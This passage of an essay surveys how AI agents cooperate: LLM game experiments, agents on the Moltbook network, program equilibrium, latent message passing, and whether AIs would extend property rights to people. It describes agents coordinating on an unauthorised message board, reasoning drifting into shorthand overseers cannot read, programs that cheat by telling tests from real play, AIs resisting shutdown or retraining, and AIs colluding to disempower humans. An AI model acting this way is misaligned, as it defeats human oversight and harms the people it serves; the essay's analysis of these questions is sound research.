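The researchers had already run the experiment with Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. These older models also cooperated more when a picture of the partner's face showed joy after mutual cooperation, and less when it showed joy after the partner exploited them. In the newer models, facial expressions had no overall effect, although they could still matter when the other signs conflicted. In a control game where cooperating is always best for the player, the older models cooperated only about 60 percent of the time, while the newer ones did so in every run. So the older models responded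 to reputations and faces in a recognisably human way without reliably understanding what their choices would earn. The newer ones understood the payoffs better and relied less on faces, which fits the idea that models use human cues less when those cues add little. But the two sets of models differ in their training and size as well as their reasoning.

Company policy may affect how a model cooperates more than learning from human text does. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. The models performed similarly in games of competition and coordination, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The rate fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent across successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent across Google's Flash models.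 The company that made a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, its generation or whether it was a reasoning model. Some of the variation may come from differences in opponents, because many of the larger models played each game only once against each fixed strategy, while the smaller ones also played each other.

These trends run in opposite directions, so later training on human text and rewards doesn't push all models the same way. Human-like cooperation in a finished product may come from the examples and preferences its developer chose, rather than from the original text or the model's own discovery.

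The models also differed in the tenth and last round, when the other player can no longer retaliate against cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth. People in such experiments typically cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round. Opus behaved like an agent that values cooperation for itself, and Gemini like one that values it as a means. Affonso adds that Opus may not have applied the reasoning that favors cheating at the end.

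A model can depart from typical human behaviour without finding a better strategy. GPT-5 Nano defected in almost every round, which people don't typically do. The game used Axelrod's payoffs, so against a tit-for-tat partner, defecting in all ten rounds earns 5 + 9 × 1 = 14 points, while cooperating until the last round and then defecting earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32.

### Which stage of training makes the difference

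Comparing finished models can't show which part of their training changed them. Liu, Du and colleagues (*Coopshift*, 2026) compared successive versions of seven small open models: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in several games and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty.

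Showing the longer record lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point on average in the base models, 8 points in the versions trained on examples, and 11 in those that also had reward training. Most of the increase in the effect therefore appeared before any reward training, though results varied widely between models. Liu and colleagues suggest that the copies may have made each other less cooperative. One agent stops cooperating after its partner defects, the partner sees this and stops too, and neither readily starts again, while a longer record keeps old defections visible.

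Much of the base models' apparent generosity may be indifference to the payoffs. In one game, a player could give up some of its own payoff to benefit two others. The base models did so about 54 percent of the time, whether the benefit was large or small relative to the sacrifice. A player choosing at random would do so 50 percent of the time. The further-trained versions gave only about 10 percent of the time. Randomness can't explain everything the base models did, because in another game they volunteered between 70 and 81 percent of the time, and did so less as volunteering required a larger sacrifice.

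### Arguments inside a model

Reward training can also strengthen a human pattern. Evans and colleagues based their claim that reasoning is social on *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026). The study compared the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B with ordinary models from the same families on 8,262 problems, using another language model to identify conversational patterns in the written reasoning. After allowing for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was about 35 percentage points more likely than its ordinary counterpart's to contain questions followed by answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective. For QwQ-32B the differences were 46 and 38 points. Larger ordinary models showed no more of these patterns than smaller ones.

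Kim and colleagues found that conversation-like reasoning becomes more common when only correct answers earn a reward, in small models working on tasks such as an arithmetic puzzle. Models first shown examples of reasoning written as conversation improved faster than models shown monologues, especially early on. So the human pattern was useful, and models that started with it had less searching to do.

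The marking method could exaggerate how social this is, since a person checking a sum alone also writes "wait" and starts again. A judge looking for questions and disagreements will also miss any useful pattern that doesn't resemble conversation, just as a probe for king safety can't reveal a chess concept that people have never named.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes models drifting away from human language under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A model that learns from written demonstrations is scored on predicting every word of the reasoning, which keeps it close to ordinary language. RLVR rewards only the final answer, so a correct answer scores the same whether the model reasoned in plain English or private shorthand. The paper reports that leading models increasingly use odd grammar and vocabulary, which readers sometimes can't follow,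 and that familiar words can take on new meanings.

The two findings are compatible. Raising an objection helps a model catch its mistakes, while wording it clearly helps only a reader, so rewarding correct answers can preserve the objections but not their clarity. Agents rewarded for a joint result might similarly keep making offers and objections but stop putting them in language that people understand. The Hanabi agents did something similar with their private hints, though they had never learned human language.

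### A social network for agents

Researchers design the games in these experiments and choose what the agents can do. AI agents have more freedom on Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where they post, comment and vote while people mostly watch. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports more than two million registered agents.

In aggregate, activity on the site resembles human activity. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) finds that short chains of contacts link agents across the whole network, as they do among people. *MoltNet* (2026), which follows 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they post more after receiving many votes, adopt the customs of particular communities and object when others break them. But a written rebuke requires almost no sacrifice from an agent, so it is much weaker evidence of a willingness to enforce norms than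 giving up resources to punish someone would be.

On closer study, the agents seem less like people. *Form Without Function* (2026) finds negligible reciprocity and very little argument. This is closer to *MoltNet*'s findings than it seems, since agents could rebuke strangers without continuing the exchange. *MoltNet* itself describes agents that withdraw from personal conflicts instead of escalating them, and contrasts this with human behavior.

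It is also hard to tell whether this conduct comes from the agents or from people. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), an agent's human owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting habits, and people have bypassed the site's checks on who is an agent to run spam campaigns. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a set of rules instructing an agent to start conversations, take positions and act without waiting for human input. Following these instructions will make an agent look spontaneous.

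Changes in the instructions help to separate the two influences. *Form Without Function* reports that the volume of posts, comments and votes shifted overnight when the site imposed hard limits, so people's instructions were driving the volume. The agents' flattering tone and uniform vocabulary persisted, which suggests that these came from the models themselves. They look more like the manner of a trained assistant than like friendship or rivalry. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation had coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had authorised, which is a clearer case of agents using a familiar human device unasked.

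### Where the two readings predict different things

Cooperation with a reliable partner in a long game doesn't show which of these readings is right, because human habit, game theory and the pursuit of points would all lead to it. Two other tests are more informative: a game with a known last round, where habit and theory diverge, and human signals, such as an apology or a friendly face, that earn no points. If imitation runs deep, a model should still respond to such signals after much more reward training. If imitation is superficial, the model should stop responding to them but continue to repay useful favours.

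Researchers would have to increase the amount of reward training in steps and run the same tests after each. Liu and colleagues did a little of this when they followed one model, Nemotron-Cascade, through seven stages. When given a longer history, every later stage lost more cooperation than the base model did. Yet one late round of reward training, aimed at instruction following, raised cooperation overall. Cooperation can therefore fall and recover, so a single comparison between an early and a late model could measure it at either point.

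Changing a model's partners would test whether it uses human conduct as a tool or repeats it out of habit. Researchers could give the model the same record of past play but tell it in one case that its partner is a person and in another that it is a program. They could then let it play many rounds with programs that ignore apologies and reputations but return favours. If the model kept apologising to these programs instead of adjusting its manner to each partner, it would be acting out of habit.

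Developers' preferences complicate any test of whether AI agents keep the social strategies they learned by imitating people. Rewarding agents for sounding considerate could preserve manners that rewarding only results would remove. The strongest evidence that imitated strategies last would therefore come from agents that still used them after long training in which neither people nor models trained to judge like people had scored how the agents treated each other.

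## Ways of cooperating that programs have and people lack

Strategies that machines learned from people would matter less if machines had better ones of their own. AIs might cooperate by inspecting each other's minds, redesigning themselves or jointly building an AI they trust. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that AIs might also fuse into a single mind. They admit such steps may look like a lot of trouble, but think a guarantee that nobody will break a deal would make many new deals possible.

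Each of these would replace a different human arrangement. If the cloth dealer's AI could read the mind of the grain dealer's AI, it would have little use for references, gossip or witnesses. An AI that rebuilt itself so that it couldn't break its word would achieve what people attempt with oaths and deposits. A jointly built AI would take the place of a trustee or a court, which acts for parties who don't trust each other. Two AIs that fused would no longer need a contract between them, like two firms that merge because they keep quarrelling over their contract.

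Nobody has tried any of this with minds like those Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. But since the 1980s, game theorists have studied a much simpler case, in which the players are short computer programs that can read each other's code.

### Programs that compare their code

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) supposes that two players each write a program to choose their move in a game. A shared computer runs both programs and lets each read the other's text. The programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own program.

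His program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both dealers submit it, they send their goods and earn 3 each. If the grain dealer submits anything else, the cloth dealer's program keeps her cloth, so he earns at most 1. This works even if the dealers trade only once and nobody else hears how they behaved. Unlike in the repeated game, the size of the temptation doesn't matter, because a program that differs from hers never receives any cloth.

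People have weaker versions of this. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* counts legal contracts as conditional commitments, since each side binds itself to perform if the other does. It also counts a shop's promise to match any competitor's price. If every shop makes that promise, cutting prices wins no customers, and they can all charge what a monopolist would. Programs that commit to each other could keep prices high in the same way, so better cooperation among machines isn't necessarily good for those who deal with them.

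Tennenholtz's program has an obvious weakness, which is that it recognises only exact copies of itself. According to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), two such programs will defect if one has an added comment, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques. The Hanabi agents from separate training runs had a similar problem with their private codes. A programmer could add a list of acceptable partners, but someone would have to decide which programs to include.

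### Programs that look for a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could determine which opponents to trust. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so no opponent can exploit it by defecting, as long as FairBot's logic is sound.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, although this seems to require an endless regress in which each must prove what the other will do, which depends on what the other can prove about it. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can also prove P. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If P were provable, each program would find a proof that its opponent cooperates and would therefore cooperate, which would make P true. The system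 can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that this still works when the programs can only consider proofs up to a large but finite length. Over several talks, they asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the result. After five minutes of discussion, around 95 percent guessed that the proof search would fail and the programs would defect.

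A reversed version of this program cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, because by the same theorem each can prove that the other will defect. This happens even though the program sounds kinder than the original, since it gives strangers the benefit of the doubt and never exploits anyone. Critch and colleagues warn that something similar could happen to human organisations that cooperate only because they know too little to expect betrayal. If they became transparent to each other, expecting betrayal could cause it. So transparency produces cooperation only if the parties also have suitable rules for responding to what they learn.

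FairBot improves on exact matching because it depends on what a program does, not on how it is written. Two versions can cooperate even if they use different programming languages or somewhat different systems of logic. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which Barasz and colleagues regard as a waste. Their PrudentBot also checks that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects, and it defects against any opponent that wouldn't. They argue that you wouldn't infect your friends to repay a cold virus that could mutate and put you in hospital but doesn't.

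Many people would think it especially mean to cheat someone because he trusts everyone, so here a machine's rule could differ from ours in content as well as mechanism. But a machine may still have a selfish reason not to cheat the trusting. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld imagines a player who picks at random between a program that always cooperates and one that cooperates only with those who would cooperate with the first. Anyone who cheats trusting programs will sometimes meet the second program, which won't cooperate with them.

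### Programs that simulate each other

A less mathematical approach is to run the other program and see what it does, but two programs that both did this would run each other forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that uses randomness to avoid this loop. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

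Suppose ε is 0.05 and two of these programs meet. The first usually simulates the second, which usually simulates the first, and so on, for an average of 0.95/0.05 = 19 simulations. Eventually one run cooperates without simulating. The run that started it copies that choice, and so does each earlier run, back to the first. Both programs therefore always cooperate and earn 3.

A program that always cheats gets the other's goods only when the 5 percent chance comes up, so it earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2. Occasional cheating fails too. If an opponent cheats 1 percent of the time, each cheat gains it 2, which adds 0.02 to its average. But the simulation also shows it cheating 1 percent of the time, so Oesterheld's program withholds its goods in 0.95 percent of cases. Each of those loses the opponent 3, or about 0.0285 on average. More generally, an opponent that cheats a fraction δ of the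 time earns

3 − (1 − 3ε)δ − (1 − ε)δ².

Full cooperation (δ = 0) is the best reply as long as ε is at most 1/3. Setting ε is a compromise between losing less to cheats and finishing sooner:

| ε | A constant cheat earns | The program earns against it | Average simulations when it meets its copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.20 | 0.70 | 2.3 |
| 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 0.99 | 99 |

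Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat. Cooperating outright is like the opening move, and copying the simulated move is like copying the previous round. The programs play only once and need no reputation or court, but they still use an old human strategy, with simulation replacing years of trade.

The method has limits that exact matching lacks. If a successful cheat were worth 8 instead of 5, each cheat would gain 5 and lose at most 3, so no value of ε would deter occasional cheating. The method also fails if the opponent can tell a simulation from the real trade, because it will then cooperate in the simulation, cheat in the trade and earn 5. This is a serious worry for systems clever enough to notice when somebody is testing them.

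With three players, each run has to simulate the other two. If ε is 0.05, each run starts 1.9 more on average, so the simulations may multiply without end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) identifies this problem, and *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* describes programs that finish even with more than two players.

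*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and FairBot cooperate with each other. A likely reason is that his program copies its opponent, which makes it easy to prove things about. The result is encouraging for the idea that machines could cooperate with strangers, because two designers who had never spoken could choose different methods and their programs could still cooperate.

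### Copies that recognise each other

Exact copies may not need to study each other. If two identical programs face the same choice with the same information, they will do the same thing, so the only possible results are 3 each or 1 each. Barasz and colleagues quote an older comparison with two good students who must get the same answer to the same sum. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Many decision theorists reject it, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, and cheating earns more whatever the other does. Being copies didn't make OpenAI's o1 agents cooperative in Li and Shirado's experiment.

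Two copies of a language model that work for different people share the numbers inside the network (its weights) but have different instructions and different records of what has happened. The cloth dealer, for example, may have told her copy to cheat when it is safe. Tennenholtz's guarantee requires the copies to compare everything that affects their choices and find no differences, and two traders with different goods to sell will never match completely.

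Copies with the same owner can also use recognition to help some of them win at the others' expense. In 2004 a team from the University of Southampton entered 60 programs in a rerun of Axelrod's tournament. The programs couldn't read each other's code, so each opened with a fixed sequence of moves that served as a password. When two of them recognised each other, one cooperated for the rest of the match and let the other cheat it. The favoured programs took the top three places, while many of those they had cheated finished near the bottom.

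Each such pair earned 5 a round between them, when two honest partners would have earned 6. The plan succeeded because the tournament rewarded the best single score, so the result is evidence of what copies will do for a common owner, but it isn't evidence that sacrifice is efficient. The plan resembles Shulman's superorganisms, whose members accept losses for the group. Filan describes a later contest in which players bet on the winner and submitted up to three programs each, which could read each other. He realised afterwards that he should have written two programs to feed points to the third.

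Programs that recognize each other by a password can be exploited by anyone who learns it. An outsider who knew the Southampton sequence could have collected 5 points a round from a program designed to let its partner exploit it. Oesterheld recalls a tournament around 2014 in which many programs checked whether an opponent's code contained particular words. As he remembers it, the winner included those words in its code and defected.

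### Exchanging thoughts without words

Patel's automated firms pass internal representations to each other instead of sentences, and researchers have begun to build simple versions of this. As a language model reads, it stores numbers that represent what it has read. Cache-to-Cache, a method from 2025, translates one model's stored numbers into a form that another model can use directly. LatentMAS, also from 2025, lets several agents work from shared internal states without writing messages to one another.

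Methods like these could do much of what meetings and reports do for people. They help most when the agents want the same thing but have trouble getting a complicated thought across. Between the two dealers, the difficulty is that either might lie, with numbers as well as with words. If the grain dealer's AI sends a record of its internal state, the cloth dealer's AI still has to find out whether its partner is really acting on that state. Accepting a stranger's numbers could also be dangerous, because they feed straight into the receiver's own thinking, where they may be harder to doubt than a sentence would be. I therefore expect direct exchange to spread inside firms well before it changes how firms deal with each other.

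### Reading a mind that nobody wrote

FairBot is a few lines long and its author knows what each line is for, whereas a trained network may contain billions of numbers that no programmer chose. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer warn in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that proving anything about what a large network will do may be difficult or impossible. They prefer simulation partly because a program can run a network without proving anything about it.

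The other way around this problem is the redesign that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, which needn't involve the whole mind. The grain dealer's AI could leave the decision about the cart to a short program and make only that program public. Its partner would then have to understand twenty lines of code instead of a network. Critch and colleagues point out that programs which cooperate only when they can prove their opponent will cooperate reward this kind of clarity, because they won't cooperate with an honest opponent whose code is too tangled for such a proof. The researchers leave open whether a population containing such programs would become easier to read over time.

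Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models read short programs. They gave the models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when the researchers removed comments and revealing names, and 84 percent when they replaced every name with a meaningless string.

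Suppose a dealer's AI read every program with 88 percent accuracy and cooperated only with those it judged honest. A cheat would fool it 12 percent of the time and earn an average of 0.12 × 5 + 0.88 × 1 = 1.48. Two honest dealers would still do better, averaging about 2.87 even though they sometimes misjudged each other. But this calculation assumes that the mistakes are accidental. Those 239 programs weren't written to deceive a reader, and a cheat who could try a thousand versions in private would submit one that the reader misjudged.

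Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write the programs. The agents all used the same model, Kimi K2, and rewrote their code over ten stages after seeing the opponent's previous version. In each stage the programs played ten rounds and could read each other's current code while they ran. Some agents were told to maximise their own score, some to do so without exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

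The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they also became simpler, as the agents stopped analysing code and settled on variants of tit for tat. Although the agents could cooperate by reading each other's code, they mostly went back to a strategy that people use. The experiment made this easy, because ten rounds leave room for retaliation and tit for tat was surely in the model's training data. A single round between strangers would better test whether agents use visible code when they need it.

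Agents told to deceive wrote misleading programs but didn't do much better than their opponents. The researchers then used the scores to simulate populations competing over many generations. In the prisoner's dilemma, both the cooperative type and the deceptive type could remain stable. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that only maximised their own score took over. Visible code evidently didn't guarantee honest dealing, even in two-player games where each program was a few dozen lines long.

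Another drawback of complete openness is that it would reveal more than an AI's honesty. If the grain dealer's AI would accept 40 of the 100 that a deal is worth, a partner who can read this will offer 40. Oesterheld similarly says that firms hide how their trading programs work because one side's gain in trading is usually the other's loss. AIs would want an inspection that revealed whether they would keep a deal but not how little they would settle for. An auditor whom both sides trusted could read everything and report only whether each would keep the deal, which is a role taken from human society even if an AI filled it.

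### Whether the code on show is the code that runs

All these results assume that the program a player reads is the program that will act. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of code artificial. The grain dealer could show an honest program and run another, or run the honest one during the inspection and replace it afterward.

Tennenholtz deals with this by having one computer run both programs. His setting also includes an agreed programming language and a heavy penalty for submitting a faulty program. These assumptions are reasonable for a theorem, but in practice somebody would have to make them true. Both dealers must trust whoever runs the computer not to alter a program or favour a friend. They need a reason for that trust, such as the operator's reputation, regular inspection, or the fact that neither dealer controls the machine alone.

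The computer may also have no power over the goods. Tennenholtz says it only works out what each player's program chooses, and isn't necessarily the authority that carries the choice out. If the dealers are swapping files or payments, the same machine can hold both and release them together, but it can't move physical goods. A program may decide to cooperate and its owner may then keep the grain, which is the problem the dealers had at the start. They could leave both loads at a warehouse that releases them on the computer's instructions, but then they would have to trust the warehouse. So these methods look strongest for trade in things that exist inside computers and weaker for trade in physical goods.

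### Choosing between equilibria

Program equilibrium makes honest trade possible in a single meeting, but it also allows many other outcomes. Tennenholtz proved that a version of the folk theorem holds for programs even when they meet only once.

Oesterheld gives the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates 60 percent of the time. With the standard payoffs, the first earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and the second 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 5 = 3.8. The first player accepts these terms because the second has submitted a program that defects against anyone who doesn't accept them. He would do no worse by accepting even if the second cooperated only a third of the time, since he would still earn 1. He can read the other's code and see exactly what terms he faces, but this gives him no way to improve them. If both players insist on being the one who earns 3.8, each earns 1.

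Three players can have trouble agreeing even when they are all honest and transparent. Barasz and colleagues mention a prize that three programs can have only if a majority agrees how to divide it. If the prize is 100 and two of them agree to take 50 each, the third can offer one of those two 60 and keep 40. The one left with nothing can then make a better offer. Some pair can always gain by changing the deal. People end this cycle with rules about who may propose what and when the voting stops. Programs would need such a rule too, and would have to settle on it before submitting their code.

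Shared standards speed up even the search for a proof. A program that tries every possible text in alphabetical order needs time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues point out that two programs that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second. But their designers would need to know which proof to put first, so the more freedom designers have to write programs in their own way, the longer checking takes. People set up standards bodies for much the same reason.

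### Joint successors and mergers

Building a common successor seems to avoid these difficulties, because a single mind has no partner to cheat, but the AIs must first bargain over what the successor will do. Suppose one AI wants titanium cubes, another wants titanium paperclips, and together they have 100 tonnes of titanium. If each could expect 30 tonnes from a fight, as in Fearon's example, both would prefer a successor that gave each of them more than that. Any split that gives the cube maker between 30 and 70 tonnes would do this, so the AIs have to agree on a figure before they build the successor, using only the means of bargaining they already have.

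Combining the goals is also harder than it sounds. Suppose they build a successor that counts each cube and each paperclip as worth one point, and that a kilogram of titanium makes 100 cubes or 110 paperclips. The successor will score highest by making only paperclips, although the design appeared to treat both founders equally. They could instead have it maximise the number of cubes times the number of paperclips, which leads it to spend half the metal on each. Or they could tell it to use 50 tonnes for each purpose, but it would then be tracking whose metal was whose, which is very like keeping property within a single mind.

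Then they have to hand over the metal. Whoever gives up its share first risks finding that the other has kept its own, just like the dealer who sends his cart first. Handing it over a kilogram at a time would limit the risk. Each founder also has to check that the other hasn't hidden a flaw in the design, and the better engineer would have an advantage there. (Yudkowsky and Soares think people would be hopeless at this, which is one reason they expect AIs to leave people out of such deals.)

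Merging two existing minds raises the same question of shares. It is also technically difficult, because developers can't yet read a trained network's goals from its weights, let alone combine two sets of goals in agreed proportions. Judging by Hanson's argument about specialists, a merger might also lose some of the two minds' separate skills.

If a merger succeeded, it would go further than any other method here, because the two AIs that merged would never need another contract with each other. But with a thousand AIs, the first merger would leave 999 parties, which would still have to deal with one another until all of them had merged.

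### What programs would still need from institutions

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) says that cooperation takes understanding, communication and commitment, which often require institutions. The methods above fit that description. Reading each other's code helps programs understand each other and makes their commitments believable, but only if they have a trusted machine to run the code, a common format for writing it, and an accepted way to choose between equilibria. If many AIs came to rely on the same arrangements, those arrangements would be institutions.

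Critch and colleagues come closest to doing without punishment. They imagine two organisations that inspect each other thoroughly and then sign a statement that both will cooperate. Each organisation already has a firm policy of cooperating once it knows the other will, so the statement works even though it isn't a contract and nobody enforces it. I think this removes the need for punishment, at least in the simple case. But the organisations still need honest inspectors, accurate records and policies that nobody can quietly change the next day.

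So the human practices most at risk seem to be those that make up for not knowing what a partner will do, such as character references, or that threaten to punish him afterwards, such as fines. Courts also decide what a promise meant. Every act in the prisoner's dilemma is either cooperation or defection, but Oesterheld admits that even there it is unclear how a program should treat a partner who cooperates 95 percent of the time. If the grain arrives damp, both dealers' programs may have run exactly as written, and somebody still has to decide whether the delivery kept the promise.

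## Whether institutions among AIs would include people

AIs might settle their disputes in courts that would never hear a case brought by a person. This possibility is why the debate about AI institutions matters in practice to many of those who take part in it. If AIs kept property rights and laws and applied them to everyone, people could live on their savings, land and shares even after their work had lost its value, but they could lose everything if AIs applied them only to each other.

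### Hens, dodos and mice

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AIs wouldn't need to extend their property rules to people. Human law protects other animals only where that suits human values and tastes, as with the limited laws on pets and ecosystems. People didn't respect the property of dodos or, until fairly recently, that of other cultures. Two AIs could agree to leave each other's things alone unless they had negotiated a trade, without having to agree that most of the Earth's resources belonged to people, if people could offer little resistance.

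An AI might worry that a partner who robbed people would rob it next. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is unlikely. They give the example of a farmer who takes a hen's eggs. His neighbours can still lend him tools, because taking eggs from a hen doesn't suggest that he would steal from them.

However, if a stranger took the eggs, the neighbours would call him a thief, because he would be robbing the farmer. The hen is safe from strangers because somebody with legal rights has a stake in her. People might get similar protection from AIs that had lent them money or depended on their work. It would be poor protection, since those AIs could decide when a person was no longer worth protecting, as the farmer does with the hen.

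Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founders put mice in charge. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it, and the law requires the human residents to obey. The mice also own most of the property, which the residents must use for the mice's benefit. It is easy to predict that the mice would end up with little or no real power, even though nobody could predict the date of the revolution or the constitution that would follow. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same outcome for people in a world where they legally own nearly everything but AIs are far more capable.

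Unlike mice, people can read a contract and notice when somebody moves the board. A small child can't do either, yet a child who inherits a house usually keeps it, because courts and relatives would act against a guardian who sold the house and spent the money. So a large difference in ability doesn't by itself cancel a property right, but somebody powerful has to be willing to enforce it. In the mouse city, everyone who could enforce the law would gain by ignoring it.

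### Why AIs might protect weaker parties

In the discussion under his proposal to give AIs legal freedoms, Barnett accepts that people will become less important to the economy but doubts that AIs will then harm them. He reasons that when a group loses influence, it becomes easier to harm, but others also have less to gain by harming it. Hunter-gatherers, for example, hardly ever get in the way of anyone's plans today, but if they ran the world's major governments, people who disliked their policies would have a reason to oppose them.

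Barnett acknowledges the objection that people kill many wild animals without having any quarrel with them. They clear a forest to build something, and the animals die because protecting them would be a nuisance. He gives three reasons why people's position among AIs would be different.

First, people can negotiate, trade and make agreements. Even if they added little to the economy, they could still speak, plan ahead and organise, which would make them easier than deer for AIs to include in a shared system. But this doesn't explain why AIs would want to include them, and the other cultures whose property wasn't respected could negotiate too.

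The second is that AIs may protect weaker agents because they expect to be weaker themselves one day. People protect the elderly partly because they will grow old, and today's most capable AI could likewise be surpassed by better ones. But an AI has no reason to expect to become a person, so AIs could adopt a rule that protects only old AIs. Hanson's argument that a majority won't rob a minority relies on the robbers not knowing who will be next, and the line between people and machines would give AIs a very clear place to stop. The argument works better if AIs see robbing people as robbing whoever is too weak to resist, because the weaker AIs would then have reason to object.

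Barnett's third reason is that people could improve their abilities with new technology or move their minds onto computers, and so join the AIs' institutions as near equals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmenting people enough to compete with superintelligences isn't realistic, although they think people could hold back AI and work on augmentation instead. Even if Barnett is right, those institutions might protect only people who had changed enough.

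He also thinks people could do reasonably well even if AIs extorted some of their wealth, because AIs would create so much that people would still be better off than if AIs had never existed. He thinks people might even have a comfortable retirement. He admits he hasn't fully defended this.

Byrnes, who doubts that AIs would share the human drive to follow norms, replies that such protections would need to be enforced, including against the enforcers. If AIs don't care about people for their own sake, they could all gain by agreeing to wipe people out and take their property. Suppose a thousand AIs share a world with people whose property is worth 10,000. If one AI steals 10 of it, the other 999 may punish it as a thief. If all thousand take the property together and split it equally, each also gets 10, but nobody is left to punish them.

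### The game in *AI Rights for Human Safety*

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, offer the most detailed case for bringing AIs into human law, and they make it for the sake of people's safety. Their article *AI Rights for Human Safety* concerns AIs whose goals conflict with people's, who can plan strategically, and who have "moderate power". By this they mean that people can't reliably control such an AI, but it would run a real risk by fighting them. They model the relationship as a prisoner's dilemma:

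| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | 5,000 for AIs, 0 for people |
| **AIs leave people alone** | 0 for AIs, 5,000 for people | 3,000 each |

An attack here means an attempt to permanently disempower the other side, because a more limited attack would invite retaliation. An attack by people includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. As in any prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack, although both would prefer peace.

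Salib and Goldstein think current law pushes both sides into this game. An AI is its developer's property, so the developer may delete or retrain it at will. If the AI's goals overlap with the developer's by 40 percent, the developer will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. The police and the government would take the developer's side, so the AI has reason to treat people in general as its opponent. Threatening to punish the AI won't deter it, because it already expects people to shut it down.

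Simply forbidding people to delete AIs would be a fragile solution to this. In Salib and Goldstein's model, such a ban can give an AI 1,500 for obeying people who exploit it, which is more than the 1,000 it gets from mutual attack. People then get 3,500 from exploiting it. This outcome is stable, but it would not be if an unanswered attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. People would then have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 of that to obey, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The protection is also hard to believe in, because people lose whatever it gives the AI, and they may take it back.

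*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a stronger guarantee: inalienable ownership by an AI of its weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. An AI with that security would supposedly find a violent takeover too risky and expensive to attempt. By Salib and Goldstein's reasoning, the guarantee would last only if people also benefited from keeping it.

Contracts can give them that gain. An AI and a company can sign a small contract, such as one for the AI to design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. If either side broke the deal, a court could order it to pay, and the other side would still be there to collect. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since the winner of a war would leave no court to sue in. AIs would also need property rights to keep what they earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged them. Otherwise people could use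 threats to make them work.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, each honest trade earns each side 3. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001, which is more than it could get from a successful attack. Peace then becomes an equilibrium, but war is one too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking (1,000) than by waiting (0). Salib and Goldstein therefore think people should grant these rights early, while people could still profit by withholding them, because that would signal peaceful intentions more convincingly.

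Salib and Goldstein's total leaves out discounting. They say in a footnote that adding it would generally just mean more rounds, but this isn't always true. If each round counts for 0.95 of the one before, a trade worth 3 a round is worth 60 in all, and no number of rounds will bring it to 5,000. Each round would have to count for more than 0.9994 of the one before. Frequent trades would solve this. If each year counts for 0.95 of the one before, 86 trades a year are enough, and Salib and Goldstein imagine billions of agreements. Still, their conclusion depends on how much trade there is and how soon it happens, as well as on trade continuing indefinitely.

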